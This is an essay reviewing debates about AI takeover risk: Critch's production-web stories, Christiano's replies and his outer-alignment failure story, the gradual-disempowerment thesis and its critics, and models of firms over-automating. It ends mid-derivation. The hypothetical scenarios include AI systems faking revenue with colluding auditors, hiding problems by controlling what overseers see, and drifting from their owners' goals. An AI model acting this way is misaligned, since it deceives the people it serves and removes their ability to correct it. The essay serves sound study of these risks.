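Alexander was not confident that human owners would be enough protection, because a company can be told to maximise shareholder value without being told to keep its shareholders alive. He thought that an automated company might even be willing to destroy humanity if other automated companies could replace people as investors. One of Critch's readers made a milder version of this point about today's companies, which can raise their share price in ways that may leave their shareholders worse off. A company can poison the place where its shareholders live, exploit customers who also own its shares, or ruin a competitor that the same people have invested in.

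This objection applies to companies that serve their share price. Christiano's argument is about aligned companies, whose owners would not want to be poisoned.

### Christiano's question

Critch posted the production web stories on 31 March 2021. Christiano pointed out in the comments that an aligned company will also automate. It will join the same network of trades and produce about as efficiently as any other company, because that makes its owners richer. Full automation and fast deals between machines are therefore not a sign that anything has gone wrong. Christiano asked at what point such a company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests.

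An aligned steel mill would buy, sell and expand just like the one in Critch's web, but unlike that mill, it would do what its owners asked. It would pay them dividends if they wanted them. If they asked whether the furnaces were making the air unbreathable, it would tell them honestly and then act on their decision.

Christiano asked what an aligned company would be doing at each stage of Critch's story. He couldn't see why it would aim at "maximizing production" if its shareholders didn't want that. If none of the systems inside the company had that aim either, Critch needed to explain how the company came to act on it. The directors in the story can't tell whether their companies are serving people or appeasing them, but an aligned chief executive would explain this to them. At the end of the story, the companies still manage to supply one another with factories and electricity while food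 and oxygen run short. Christiano thought aligned systems would put the same effort into securing what people need to live.

He agreed that competition makes companies produce and save a great deal, but he thought it doesn't determine what anyone does with the proceeds. People who trade with one another are under the same pressure, and he thought most of what they make eventually becomes things people want. He thought that humanity, if anything, makes too little.

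On this reading, misalignment causes the disaster in the story. Christiano took Critch's description of the companies' opaque objectives to mean that the companies were misaligned. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy made the same complaint about the management assistants and the decentralised organisations, which don't share their users' goals. Aligning each system with its user would prevent the disaster, however much the automated companies traded with each other.

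Critch found the comparison with human trade less reassuring. He thought people had started down a slippery slope, because many of them already feel used by their employers in ways that have nothing to do with their values. Christiano replied that this was an important complaint, but that it showed the economy serving some people better than others. It didn't show companies failing their shareholders, which is what happens in the story. His reply is fair but limited, because aligned companies would look after their owners, while people who owned nothing would depend on the owners' goodwill or on the state.

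### The boards that stop checking

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and he objected to calling a system simply "aligned" when it is only very close to it. He pointed out that one multiplied by itself a million times is still one, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. As with Alexander's hundred layers, small errors compound like this only if nothing corrects them along the way. Critch recognised that Christiano might expect systems that start close enough to full alignment to be drawn the rest of the way, but he doubted that this would happen reliably.

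He then described how a company could become less aligned with human values while always obeying its board. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors' comments keep its decisions closer to what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. The chief executive warns that its decisions will match the directors' wishes less well, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch suggested that antitrust law might be one of the obstacles.

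Christiano considered this a central example of misalignment. In his view, a system is clearly misaligned if it keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want, or if it takes someone's property and gives it back only if the owner checks every day. He argued that alignment research exists to prevent such failures, and that one would expect them if the story's companies were built with the technology of 2021 and no further progress on alignment.

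Another reader suggested that the two men were imagining different kinds of meeting. If a small team could fix a system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned to begin with, as Critch said. If fixing it took a large part of the human effort that had gone into training it, Christiano's description was better. Critch's case is most convincing when the meetings are easy for people but slow by machine standards, such as a two-day board meeting at a company that closes deals in seconds. Even then, a well-aligned system could predict most of what its directors would say and consult them only when it was unsure, so it would lose much less time than Critch assumed.

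The boards' failure to reach an agreement also needs explaining. One reader asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't see the trap, propose a way out to its own board and then approach the other companies, whose systems would have reached the same conclusion. Kosoy similarly suggested that people could leave the design of cooperative AI to the aligned systems they already had. Christiano agreed with Critch that alignment alone doesn't make a system good at bargaining. But the companies in Critch's story succeed through quick and inventive negotiation, so it would be odd if they couldn't negotiate a general slowdown. Critch's explanation was that companies find it easier to agree on simple objectives, such as more output, than on complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values. That may be so, but a rule requiring every board to meet monthly would also be fairly simple.

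Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on competition between AI systems, agreed with Christiano and extended the argument to governments. He argued that officials would also have aligned advisers, who would warn them if unregulated automation was going to kill everyone, including the officials. Shulman thought that reasonably effective alignment would remove most of the risk. Critch asked him for a percentage and gave his own. He saw at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would each gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out against its will. He gave at most about a 3% chance to a single system taking over the world. Both figures were lower than he would have given three years earlier, though his 2024 estimate for the gradual scenario was far higher.

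### Two cultures

Christiano repeatedly argued that a company or country that spends a little on keeping people safe and comfortable falls behind a ruthless competitor only very slowly, so he asked what large advantage the ruthless one was supposed to have.

Critch answered with a story about two rival cultures, A and B, which both have powerful AI and want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares more about efficient business develops inside A. The change is too subtle for the leaders of A and B to call a meeting about it. The subculture makes A faster and more productive, for example by developing fully automated companies, until A begins to dominate or at least threaten B. By then A's leaders have little power to suppress the subculture, and B allows a similar one to develop to keep up. Influence gradually passes to people who don't much mind whether humanity survives, and eventually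 those people lose control too.

In this version the AI systems do what the members of the subculture want. Critch moved the fault from the machines to some of their owners, which anticipates his later worry about people who would be content to see machines replace humanity. This also avoids part of Christiano's objection, since aligning each system with its user doesn't help if the users are the problem. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* quotes an intermediate case from the research group AI Impacts, in which a man called Bob gets a great business and an AI system with aims of its own gets the future. Both prefer this arrangement, but it leaves the rest of the world worse off. It requires both that Bob be careless about other people and that the system be misaligned.

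But Christiano asked why the subculture would win. He argued that people who care about human flourishing can also invest for the future, and that they could give everyone rapidly rising living standards with a small fraction of their initial resources. He could see how a group might get ahead by using unsafe AI when others refused to, but Critch's scenario ruled this out by assuming that the subculture's systems did what its members wanted.

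Critch replied that when B wanted more influence, the easiest way to get it would often be to invest in the subculture's companies or copy them, which would spread them further. These companies would find it easy to work together because they all wanted the same thing. They would also have an incentive to persuade everyone else that they were harmless. Christiano agreed that the companies would have an advantage once they were worth copying, but asked what had made them better at gaining influence in the first place, which Critch had not explained.

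### Do uniform values win?

Christiano looked for a better version of Critch's argument and brought in an idea from Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and decision theory. People with different values often can't trust each other with private information. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019), the standard example is a monopolist who doesn't know what each buyer would pay. Suppose it costs a mining company 60 to dig a tonne of ore, and one steel mill would pay up to 100 for a tonne and another up to 75. If the company has to set a single price, it earns 40 by charging 100 and selling to one mill, but only 30 by charging 75 and selling to both. It therefore charges 100, and the second mill goes without ore worth 15 more to it than it cost to dig. Asking the mills what they would pay doesn't help, because the first mill would also say 75.

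If all three companies were run by copies of one AI system with the same values, they could tell each other the truth, and both mills would get their ore. Dai expected this advantage to let companies grow much larger, because disagreements between managers, workers and owners cause much of the inefficiency in big organisations.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling for systems that could be aligned with particular people, but he doubted some of the consequences. Large organisations also struggle because their plans are too complicated for anyone to communicate, and shared values wouldn't fix that. Shah also didn't see why the laws that stop monopolies from merging would disappear. Dai thought competition between countries would weaken these laws, but he compared his own reasoning to the theories that once persuaded many Western intellectuals that central planning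 would outperform markets.

When Christiano mentioned this argument, Critch said that it described an important process of the kind he had in mind and was a theme of the production web. He applied it to the parts of each culture responsible for production. These parts would cooperate so well with each other that they would overwhelm the cultures they came from, even though each was doing what its own culture wanted.

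Christiano didn't think the argument fitted the story, because the web consists of companies that compete for profit and influence. A monopoly in the web would charge other companies the most profitable price, and a company that let everyone use its infrastructure for free would lose to one that didn't. He used the example of factories in the United States and China that make the same product. An American company that freely shared its methods with Chinese companies would do worse than one that sold them. Selling them would also be better for the United States, so the industry has no special reason to cooperate across the border against the interests of both countries. He asked Critch for a concrete example of production companies cooperating in a way that let them overwhelm the cultures that built them.

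Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. This can happen, since a supplier and its customer sometimes both earn more when the price between them falls. But two companies that cared about their human owners would want that deal just as much, so it gives no advantage to companies that don't. Critch's deeper worry was about selection inside each company. The parts that are best at bargaining would tend to be fast and simple, and so less attached to human interests than the company as a whole. They might gradually take over the company through decisions that each looked good for it. That could happen, but the company would then have become misaligned, and Christiano had said from the start that misaligned companies were dangerous.

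Dai's idea is also difficult to use here because, taken to its limit, it leads to a single AI system running the whole economy, since that arrangement has the fewest conflicts of interest. A production web has many companies and no one in charge. If uniform values are such a large advantage, the web would probably be a stage on the way to a takeover by one system, whereas Critch meant his stories to show a different kind of disaster.

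### What they agreed on and what they left open

By the end of the exchange, Critch and Christiano agreed more than their opening comments suggest. Critch was willing to call the companies in his story misaligned, though he preferred "imperfectly aligned". He accepted that the long-run cost of supporting people was tiny and that better alignment would help, and he said he should have written "bargaining failure" more often in the story. Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees and that better coordination would make it easier to deploy aligned systems first. But he doubted that the research Critch recommended, on how several AI systems learn to act together, was a good way to improve coordination.

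Christiano and Critch left open how reliable a system has to be before a company will use it. Christiano saw a tension between Critch's story and his earlier argument that companies care enough about reliability to solve alignment without outside help. In the story, companies adopt systems that eventually stop paying their shareholders anything. Critch replied that companies look for enough reliability to gain an advantage over their competitors, and that this is less than a world economy would need to keep people alive. Neither expected to settle the matter in a comment thread, partly because much of the evidence about how companies make these decisions is confidential.

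Critch also never gave the example Christiano had asked for. He said he would collect the main confusions into one or more new posts. Without that example, his argument shows that competition could make misaligned companies more common, but not that it could make aligned ones abandon their owners.

### A gradual loss of control by a different route

Christiano didn't think people were safe. A week after Critch's essay appeared, he published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021). He had written it some months earlier, and Critch's essay reminded him to post it. In the story, AI systems run factories, construction and shipping, invest money and help armies choose their weapons. The economy booms, and people understand roughly what is going on. Then the work becomes too complicated for them to follow, so they judge the systems by results. Investors see their balances rise,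 customers like the products, and the cities survive in war games.

Some of the results turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People respond sensibly by penalising systems for any fraud that comes to light later and adding independent checks. The systems learn to avoid whatever people would eventually discover, which for a time is almost the same as behaving well. But a system can also keep people from discovering a problem by controlling what they see, and eventually the machines do this on a large scale. The records and cameras still show nothing wrong, and people can no longer correct anything.

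In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk about a similar scenario, Christiano said people would lose track because AI systems would be numerous and fast, and would have seen far more data about their own field than any person could. Today, people who deploy an AI system in a business usually have to understand that business quite well, but machines may take over deployment too.

The loss of understanding in this story is as gradual as anything in Critch's, but here the cause is that every machine is misaligned. When Critch asked in the comments whether the fault lay in the individual machines or in the system they formed, Christiano said that this was not a story about helpful machines whose efforts went wrong when they interacted. "Outer" in the title refers to the goals that people set in training. Those goals were wrong because they rewarded results that looked good, and the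 machines pursue natural extensions of them. Christiano thought it rather improbable that every machine would turn out this way. He wrote the story as a case in which alignment was harder, society was more competent and the outcome was worse than he expected.

Critch had proposed reducing competitive pressure and building better institutions to watch over automated companies. One reader saw Christiano's story as a warning about relying on these measures alone, since the people in it watch their machines carefully and keep correcting them, which works for a while and then fails. More meetings between the board and the chief executive would not have helped, because the chief executive would have said that everything was fine.

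Competition still matters in Christiano's version. Shulman, who shared his view of alignment, thought competitive pressure was the main reason people would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Shah, who summarised both stories for his newsletter, also thought that each would become much less plausible if people solved either the alignment problem or the coordination problem. He guessed that technical researchers could do slightly more good by working on alignment, but thought it mattered more which problem they found interesting, and Critch agreed.

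## The view that institutions serve people only while they need them

Christiano's argument assumes that a company will keep serving people if its machines do what its owners want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason to doubt this. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they relied on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If machines take over these roles, these institutions can carry on and even grow while people lose their influence over them. The paper calls this gradual disempowerment and argues that it could become effectively irreversible.

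People deliberately influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy. But an institution that relies on people also has to keep them able and willing to take part, whether or not anyone votes for that. People in a steel town can vote for clean air, for example, but the mill also loses output, and the government loses income tax, when workers are too ill to come in. Full automation would remove institutions' need to keep people able and willing to take part, and the authors think people's deliberate influence would weaken as a result.

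In Critch's account, competition drives the whole process, and a world without rivalry would have little to fear from a production web. Kulveit also sees competition as the main reason that firms and states would replace people, but on his view even a world government with no rivals could stop educating its citizens, or stop listening to them, and lose nothing by it. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed" in an interview published in January 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He said a government of machines wouldn't scare him much if people were still indispensable in some important roles, but a human dictator who didn't need human citizens would.

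Institutions can stop serving people even if no company is misaligned in the ordinary sense. A mill's purchasing system buys the cheapest ore and a finance ministry's system raises revenue, both as intended. But people who don't own the mill and pay little tax are no longer relevant to either goal.

### Wages, decisions and spending

The economic loss starts with wages. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) modelled an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In his model, computers take over every task that growth depends on, and people keep at most some of the other tasks. Wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero.

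The share of the economy paid as wages can approach zero without anyone's pay falling. Suppose wages total 60 in an economy of 100, and stay at 60 as the economy grows to 6,000. Workers' share drops from 60% to 1%, and a strike by all of them would hardly reduce output. Kulveit and his co-authors consider losing that leverage as important as losing the income.

Wages might well fall too. Economists often answer fears about automation with comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain from trading even with someone who is worse at everything, because you can't do two jobs at once. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, replies that an AI system can, because its owner can start another copy. A person's work is then worth no more than the cost of running that copy. He estimates that if future systems replaced all labour as cheaply as today's replace routine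 copywriting, the principle would still hold, but at a wage 10,000 times below the legal minimum. With the US federal minimum at $7.25, that is less than a tenth of a cent an hour. Hiring also takes effort, so firms wouldn't bother at that wage. Duvenaud compares it to employing 12-year-olds, whom most businesses wouldn't want even at a dollar an hour.

People also lose their say in how businesses run. Managers and staff have always shaped what companies do, sometimes by objecting or refusing, and a firm with no employees has nobody to do this. Duvenaud expects that putting a person in charge of anything important will come to look irresponsible, like letting a child perform surgery. Even a society that loved people and wanted to empower them would feel this pressure, because patients would be safer with a machine. Investors would expect lower returns from training people than from building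 machines, so universities and other institutions run by and for people would lose funding.

This could begin well before full automation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI rather than with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects values that people working alone wouldn't have expressed, important work could drift away from human values even while people still take part in it.

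The last economic change is in what the economy produces. Suppose that people buy 80 of the 100 units an economy makes, and firms use the other 20 to expand. Years later the economy makes 1,000 units, of which people buy 160 and firms use 840 for chips, power stations and robots. People consume twice as much as before, but their share of spending has fallen from 80% to 16%. Engineers would then have more to gain from inventing things for data centres than for kitchens. The loss of wages might shrink the market that firms depend on, which could slow the process, but people's share falls as long as spending on what machines need grows faster than spending by people.

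In a production web, the 840 units would be trade inside the loop and the 160 would be final demand. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* raises the further possibility of AI systems owning capital and spending it on their own goals. Economists would then have to count that spending as consumption too, although no person would get anything from it.

This might not hurt people for a long time. Duvenaud expects services and most goods to become much cheaper, and imagines people living in luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling. He thinks the frightening phase comes later, when something basic such as land or power runs short. A family living on an acre might then look "criminally decadent", because the same energy could run millions of artificial minds that others found more deserving. He notes that people already defend property taxes partly because the taxes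 push older owners out of houses bigger than they need.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, asked why machines would want that last acre when they could have the rest of the solar system. Duvenaud answered with the analogy of a monkey in a jungle beside a growing city. A single city government might decide to protect the forest, but if the city grows plot by plot, somebody always lives next door and wants to expand. His argument is closest to Critch's here, because the monkey can lose its forest without anyone in the city wishing it harm.

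### Why the state would stop listening

A government that taxes wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and at work. It has much less reason to do so if it taxes automated companies instead. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to rentier states, which get their income from oil or other resources rather than from their citizens' labour. It argues that governments should pass taxes on AI soon, before they lose the incentive to do so.

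The comparison is useful, but the paper overstates it by writing that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich countries, and their citizens mainly lack political power. Duvenaud describes Saudi Arabia more carefully, as a country where well-connected people hold comfortable made-up jobs and can lose them if they annoy the ruler. He contrasts it with Norway, which was already a strong democracy and managed to share its oil wealth. Norway shows that a state can keep serving its people even when much of its income doesn't depend on their labour. However, it still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, schools and army, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need its people's labour at all.

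Duvenaud also draws on a historical account in which Prussia began educating its people in the 1700s because armies with muskets were beating knights and untrained peasants, and an army with muskets needed educated men. The elite disliked the change but had to accept it. If ordinary people gained their standing partly because armies needed them, robot armies could help take it away. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes essentially the same point, arguing that AI that replaces labour reduces society's incentives to care about people and entrenches whoever already has power.

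People could still protest, but they would have fewer means of doing so. During the pandemic, Canadian truckers who objected to a vaccine rule drove to the capital and honked their horns for weeks. Duvenaud said that in future "no one will have big trucks". He also thought governments would be more inclined to restrain protest. If 30% or 40% of people had no job and lived on a state income, campaigning for a bigger one would be their best way to get ahead, and a state that let them all agitate as freely as people do now might not survive. Wiblin doubted that rivalry between countries would be fierce enough to force governments to restrain protest while citizens still had wealth and a strong interest in defending their rights. Duvenaud conceded that leaders might see the danger and agree to avoid it.

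These political changes matter for a production web because the state is the main outside check on its companies. Suppose an automated mill pollutes a town's water. Today the residents vote, pay tax and work for employers who want them healthy, so the government has several reasons to act. If nine-tenths of its revenue came from automated companies and almost none from the town, it would lose far more money by closing the mill than by ignoring the residents. The mill could then expand, displace more people and make the government even more dependent on companies like it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in the economy, politics and culture could reinforce one another in this way.

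Culture is the least developed part of the argument. Customs that ruined the people who held them used to die out, but machine-made culture could survive even if it ruined people. Duvenaud also expects people to side with the machines. When OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o in 2025, users who had become attached to it protested so strongly that the company kept it. The case shows that people will campaign for resources to go to AI, though Duvenaud admits that it isn't disempowerment, because the users got what they wanted.

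### Telling it apart from ordinary automation

Most early signs of gradual disempowerment would look like an ordinary wave of automation. The table roughly follows the order in which Duvenaud expects events to happen, with an earlier stage from *Who's in Charge?* at the top.

| Stage | What ordinary automation could also produce | What would point to disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| People work with AI | Teams using AI outcompete people working alone | Their output consistently departs from what people working alone would choose |
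| Jobs disappear | Layoffs and lower wages in some industries | Pay loses its share of income in every industry, and spending on education falls |
| Comfort | Cheap goods and rising living standards | People buy more each year, but a shrinking fraction of what the economy makes |
| Politics stops working | Politicians rely on AI advice and promise to protect jobs | Voters keep electing parties that promise human control, and none can deliver it |
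| Scarcity | Land and electricity become more expensive | Machine uses outbid people for necessities, and neither votes nor savings can stop it |

Job losses alone are weak evidence for this view. Farming once employed most people in rich countries and now employs very few, but the displaced families found other work, paid tax on it and gained political power. It would be much stronger evidence if displaced workers couldn't find other work and government revenue didn't suffer. Broken political promises are also weak evidence, since politicians broke them long before AI. They would be stronger evidence if several parties in several countries sincerely tried to restore human control over some service and failed each time for the same reason, such as their countries losing business to neighbours.

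*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a stricter test, under which people who survive are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Observers should therefore look at attempts to regain influence. A city that votes to put people back in charge of its automated water company, and succeeds, has kept more power than one that never needed to try. The paper adds that judging how much influence people have left depends partly on which kinds of influence one thinks matter, so two observers could reach different conclusions about the same country.

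Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a slow weakening followed by something quick, such as a coup, once machines do most of the military's work and few people have any connection to the state. At present, if someone announces on the radio that he is the new president, people can call soldiers they know and ask if it's true.

### Cowen and Davidson object

In the Marginal Revolution post *Gradual Empowerment?*, the economist Tyler Cowen called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but said he was "very far from convinced". He asked when humans had ever been in control. Duvenaud largely agrees that they weren't, but says this has been tolerable only because whoever was in charge needed people. Cowen's question therefore does little to weaken the argument, which is about people no longer being needed.

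Cowen's other, more serious point is that a single person would have almost no bargaining power if the rest of society united against him, but people rarely collude enough to exploit him this way. AI systems would have to collude on a huge scale to strip people of power, and systems in China and America seem unlikely to do so. He expects AI to be cheap and widely owned, with many checks and balances.

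This argument works well against a story in which machines conspire, but the production-web story involves no conspiracy. The monkey in Duvenaud's jungle would be safer if the city were better coordinated. The lone individual is also a poor comparison, because many employers and shops gain by dealing with him, and each would abandon any plan to exclude him. Someone with nothing to offer couldn't count on companies competing for his custom, even if no cartel shut him out. Checks and balances among companies stop any one of them from dominating, but they don't guarantee people a share. Wide human ownership would guarantee one if it lasted, but Cowen gives little reason to expect that beyond the low cost of copying models.

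Tom Davidson, who has studied how AI could help small groups seize power, focused on ownership in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes he described as very rough. He accepted that wages would disappear but argued that people would still own the capital and so receive all the income. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it at more than 50%. He agreed that most people might lose power, but he couldn't see how the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would lose theirs, because truthful AI systems would warn them and they would have so few others to bargain with. He guessed that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

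Economists who study inequality often predict concentration too. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell argues that Thomas Piketty's theory of ever-growing inequality is probably right about the future, though it was probably wrong about the past, when extra hammers were worth little without people to use them.

Kulveit answered Davidson in the comments that property and taxation both depend on the state, so they can't protect people from a state that has stopped needing them. He also doubted that a few dozen people control states and large companies even now. He thought the person at the top often serves the institution, and that AI systems built for a government would be loyal to it rather than to its president. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king can't spend it. Davidson asked why the people in office wouldn't notice and change the AI systems'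 goals, and why a system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's declared aim of protecting its people. Another reader objected to the British example because English kings lost their power through civil war, a beheading and an invasion rather than gradually.

Kulveit has compared some responses to the paper to a shell game. Asked how people would keep influence over the economy, a critic points to the state, and when asked about the state, the critic points to voters' wealth or to culture, so each source of human power is always explained by another. This is a fair complaint about circular arguments, and Davidson comes close to making one when he argues that culture depends on wealth and that taxes would protect wealth. But the complaint fails if any one source of power can last without the others. Davidson thinks that ownership can, and Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story"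 for how people would permanently lose even a small income from it.

A year after the paper, *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* turned the criticism on economists. Kulveit argues that their models rest on unstated assumptions, including that property is secure, human preferences are stable and machines own nothing, and that advanced AI could make all of these false. A capable enough system might change what people want as easily as parents change the wishes of a five-year-old. If an analysis relies on ten such assumptions and each is 60% likely to hold, he calculates, the chance that all ten hold is 0.6%.

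One commenter on *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* asked for an example of a model whose conclusion fails, and noted that predictions of a shrinking labour share seem to survive Kulveit's objections. Kulveit named Trammell's essay and a paper by Daron Acemoglu, and put the chance that their central assumptions hold at about 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Those estimates treat the assumptions as independent, and the same method would make his own forecast unlikely too, since it also needs a long series of things to happen. The commenter was right about the labour share, but that helps Kulveit, since Restrepo's result supports the first step of his argument. The economists haven't shown that owners stay in charge afterwards, because their models usually assume it.

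### Would people let it happen?

The most sustained criticism comes from outside economics. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, examines the paper alongside a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and finds that in both, each loss makes the next more likely and nothing counteracts the process. People appear as onlookers, although technological upheavals have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. Jedlička acknowledges that Kulveit and his co-authors mention revolt, but only in passing, on the assumption that AI-equipped security forces would contain it.

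He expects conflict between people. Those whose living depends on AI companies might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", and those who had lost work or independence might form a movement against them. He sees early signs of this in hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers did. He also doubts the change would be uniform, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently and protect workers to different degrees.

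If enough people fear gradual disempowerment, their reaction could prevent it and make the warnings about it false. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a point at which people expect transformative AI so strongly that they redirect its development before it arrives.

Jedlička is right that the smooth version is unlikely, but his precedents are weaker evidence about whether resistance would succeed. The Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and he acknowledges that the direct effect was often short-lived. Workers made their later gains while factories still needed them. The Hollywood writers had power over the studios because the studios wanted scripts. Strikes work by withholding something useful, so they lose force as the strikers become less useful, as Kulveit and his co-authors predict they will. Jedlička also concedes that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order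 for decades, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt came.

Timing therefore matters a lot. One of Jedlička's examples suggests how early action could last. Britain settled a fight between rival railway gauges by law in 1846, and such choices become hard to undo once everyone has built around them. Davidson thinks a slow danger leaves plenty of time, since people would understand it better as it unfolded and could use AI to respond. Duvenaud is less sure, because people saw the First World War coming and couldn't stop it. He says the outcome depends on whether the ability to coordinate improves enough before human influence declines too far. If he's right, even resistance that only delays the decline could help a lot.

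Expected resistance is therefore a good reason to think gradual disempowerment is less likely, but it doesn't refute the argument. If a strike wins only ten more years of employment, the next generation will have less to bargain with. A strike could protect people even after nobody needs their work if it won them enforceable rights to land, income and a veto over automated companies, provided that they also kept some control over whoever enforces those rights.

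## Whether firms can prosper without human customers

Because people buy what companies make, companies have a selfish reason not to automate them out of the economy. If machines do all the work and nobody earns anything, it is hard to see who would buy the output. Fortune (2026) reported that a February 2026 essay about the near future imagined white-collar workers losing their jobs while the owners of computing power grew rich. The essay called the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". If that is right, a production web would lose its customers long before people ran out of farmland.

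Wages don't fall to zero in Restrepo's model, so the premise that people would earn nothing is a little too strong. But wages become such a small share of income that firms would have to sell most of their output to buyers other than wage earners.

### Why firms might destroy their own market

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why even a sensible company might keep automating until it ruins its own market. In an example with invented numbers, ten identical firms share an industry's sales equally. A worker costs 100 a day, and a machine that does the same task costs 40, so a firm saves 60 by replacing her. She then spends 80 less on the industry's products. The firm that laid her off loses only a tenth of those sales, or 8, so it gains 52 whatever its rivals do. But if all ten firms replace a worker, each saves 60 and loses 80 in sales. Every firm ends up 20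 a day worse off, and each replaced worker loses a wage of 100 a day.

In the general model, *w* is the wage, *s* is the saving from automating a task, and *N* is the number of firms. Workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on the industry's products, and new jobs or benefits replace a fraction *η* of the income that laid-off workers lose. Automating one task therefore costs the whole industry

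$$\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w$$

in sales. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and *k* measures how quickly the difficulty rises. The share of tasks that a firm automates when it decides alone, and the share that would earn all the firms the most, are

$$\alpha_{\text{alone}} = \frac{s-\ell/N}{k}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{together}} = \frac{s-\ell}{k}$$

The only difference is that a firm deciding alone counts one *N*th of the lost sales. One of the paper's examples has seven firms, machines that cost 30% of the wage, workers who spend half their income in the industry, and benefits or new jobs that replace 30% of lost pay. With *k* equal to the wage, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all of them would profit most at 35%. At 35%, a firm's profit rises by about 6% of its old wage bill, and at 65% it rises by less than 2%. The trap wastes most of the gain from automation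 in this case, but firms still earn more than before. They end up poorer only when the lost sales are large compared with the savings, as in the example with ten firms.

The gap widens as the number of competitors grows, because each bears a smaller part of the loss. A monopolist bears the whole loss, so it has no such gap. Better AI also widens the gap. If a machine produces more than the worker it replaces, each firm automates further to try to take sales from its rivals, and these efforts cancel out when every firm makes them.

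Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that automating it costs other firms. In the example with ten firms, the tax would be 72. A firm that automated would save 60, lose 8 in sales and pay 72 in tax, leaving it 20 worse off, which is what each firm would lose if all ten automated without the tax. They find that other policies do less. A universal basic income raises every firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it automates, and a tax on profits takes the same proportion either way, so neither affects the decision. Retraining and giving workers shares both narrow the gap between what benefits one firm and what benefits the industry. An agreement between firms would not hold, because each gains by breaking it. The paper acknowledges that if one country introduced the automation tax alone, automation could move abroad.

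All this depends on who spends. In the basic model, demand comes from workers, plus a fixed amount from elsewhere, and the owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. An extension of the model lets them spend some. In the example with ten firms, the owners couldn't make up the shortfall in demand even if they spent their entire savings of 60, but in the example with seven firms they would only need to spend half their savings. There needn't be many buyers, either. One reader of *Ascended Economy?* expected a few million exceptionally wealthy people, the owners of the first AI systems, to remain as consumers even if everyone else became obsolete.

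The model also leaves out what happens to the 40 that each firm pays for its machine. In practice it would go to a chipmaker, a robot maker and a power company, which would spend it on equipment. Because the model covers only one industry and one period, it cannot include a firm that buys machines to produce more next year. It is therefore good evidence that competing firms would automate too much, but much weaker evidence that they would fail without human customers. The result about basic income supports this, since the payments would keep people shopping while the layoffs continued.

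Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that the clearest sign of the trap would be profits falling as layoffs spread, and that this would require faster and larger job losses than any so far. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Imas found that an economy would shrink only under assumptions that are probably too extreme. He thinks slower growth is more likely, as income shifts from workers to owners who spend less of it. One of his remedies is a sovereign wealth fund that would give people a stake in capital's growing share of income.

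### Companies as each other's customers

Companies already buy a great deal from each other, and they could buy more. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) considers an economy in which people receive minimal wages and no profits, or there are no people. Demand would then consist almost entirely of firms' investment, meaning what they buy to produce more. Such an economy could keep going as long as it produced enough to replace and add to what it used up.

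The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to answer this question in the 1930s. His model lists goods and processes, and each process uses up some goods and produces others one period later. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) explains that the system is closed, so goods can be made only from other goods within it. The aim is to find the largest growth factor that every good can sustain at once. The economy expands if this factor is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, whether or not anyone wants the goods for their own sake.

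When each good has only one process, the growth factor is easy to calculate. Write the inputs as a matrix *A*, in which each column lists what it takes to make one unit of a good. To make the amounts *x* next period, the economy needs the amounts *Ax* now. If all the goods grow together by a factor *ρ*, and the economy reinvests everything, then

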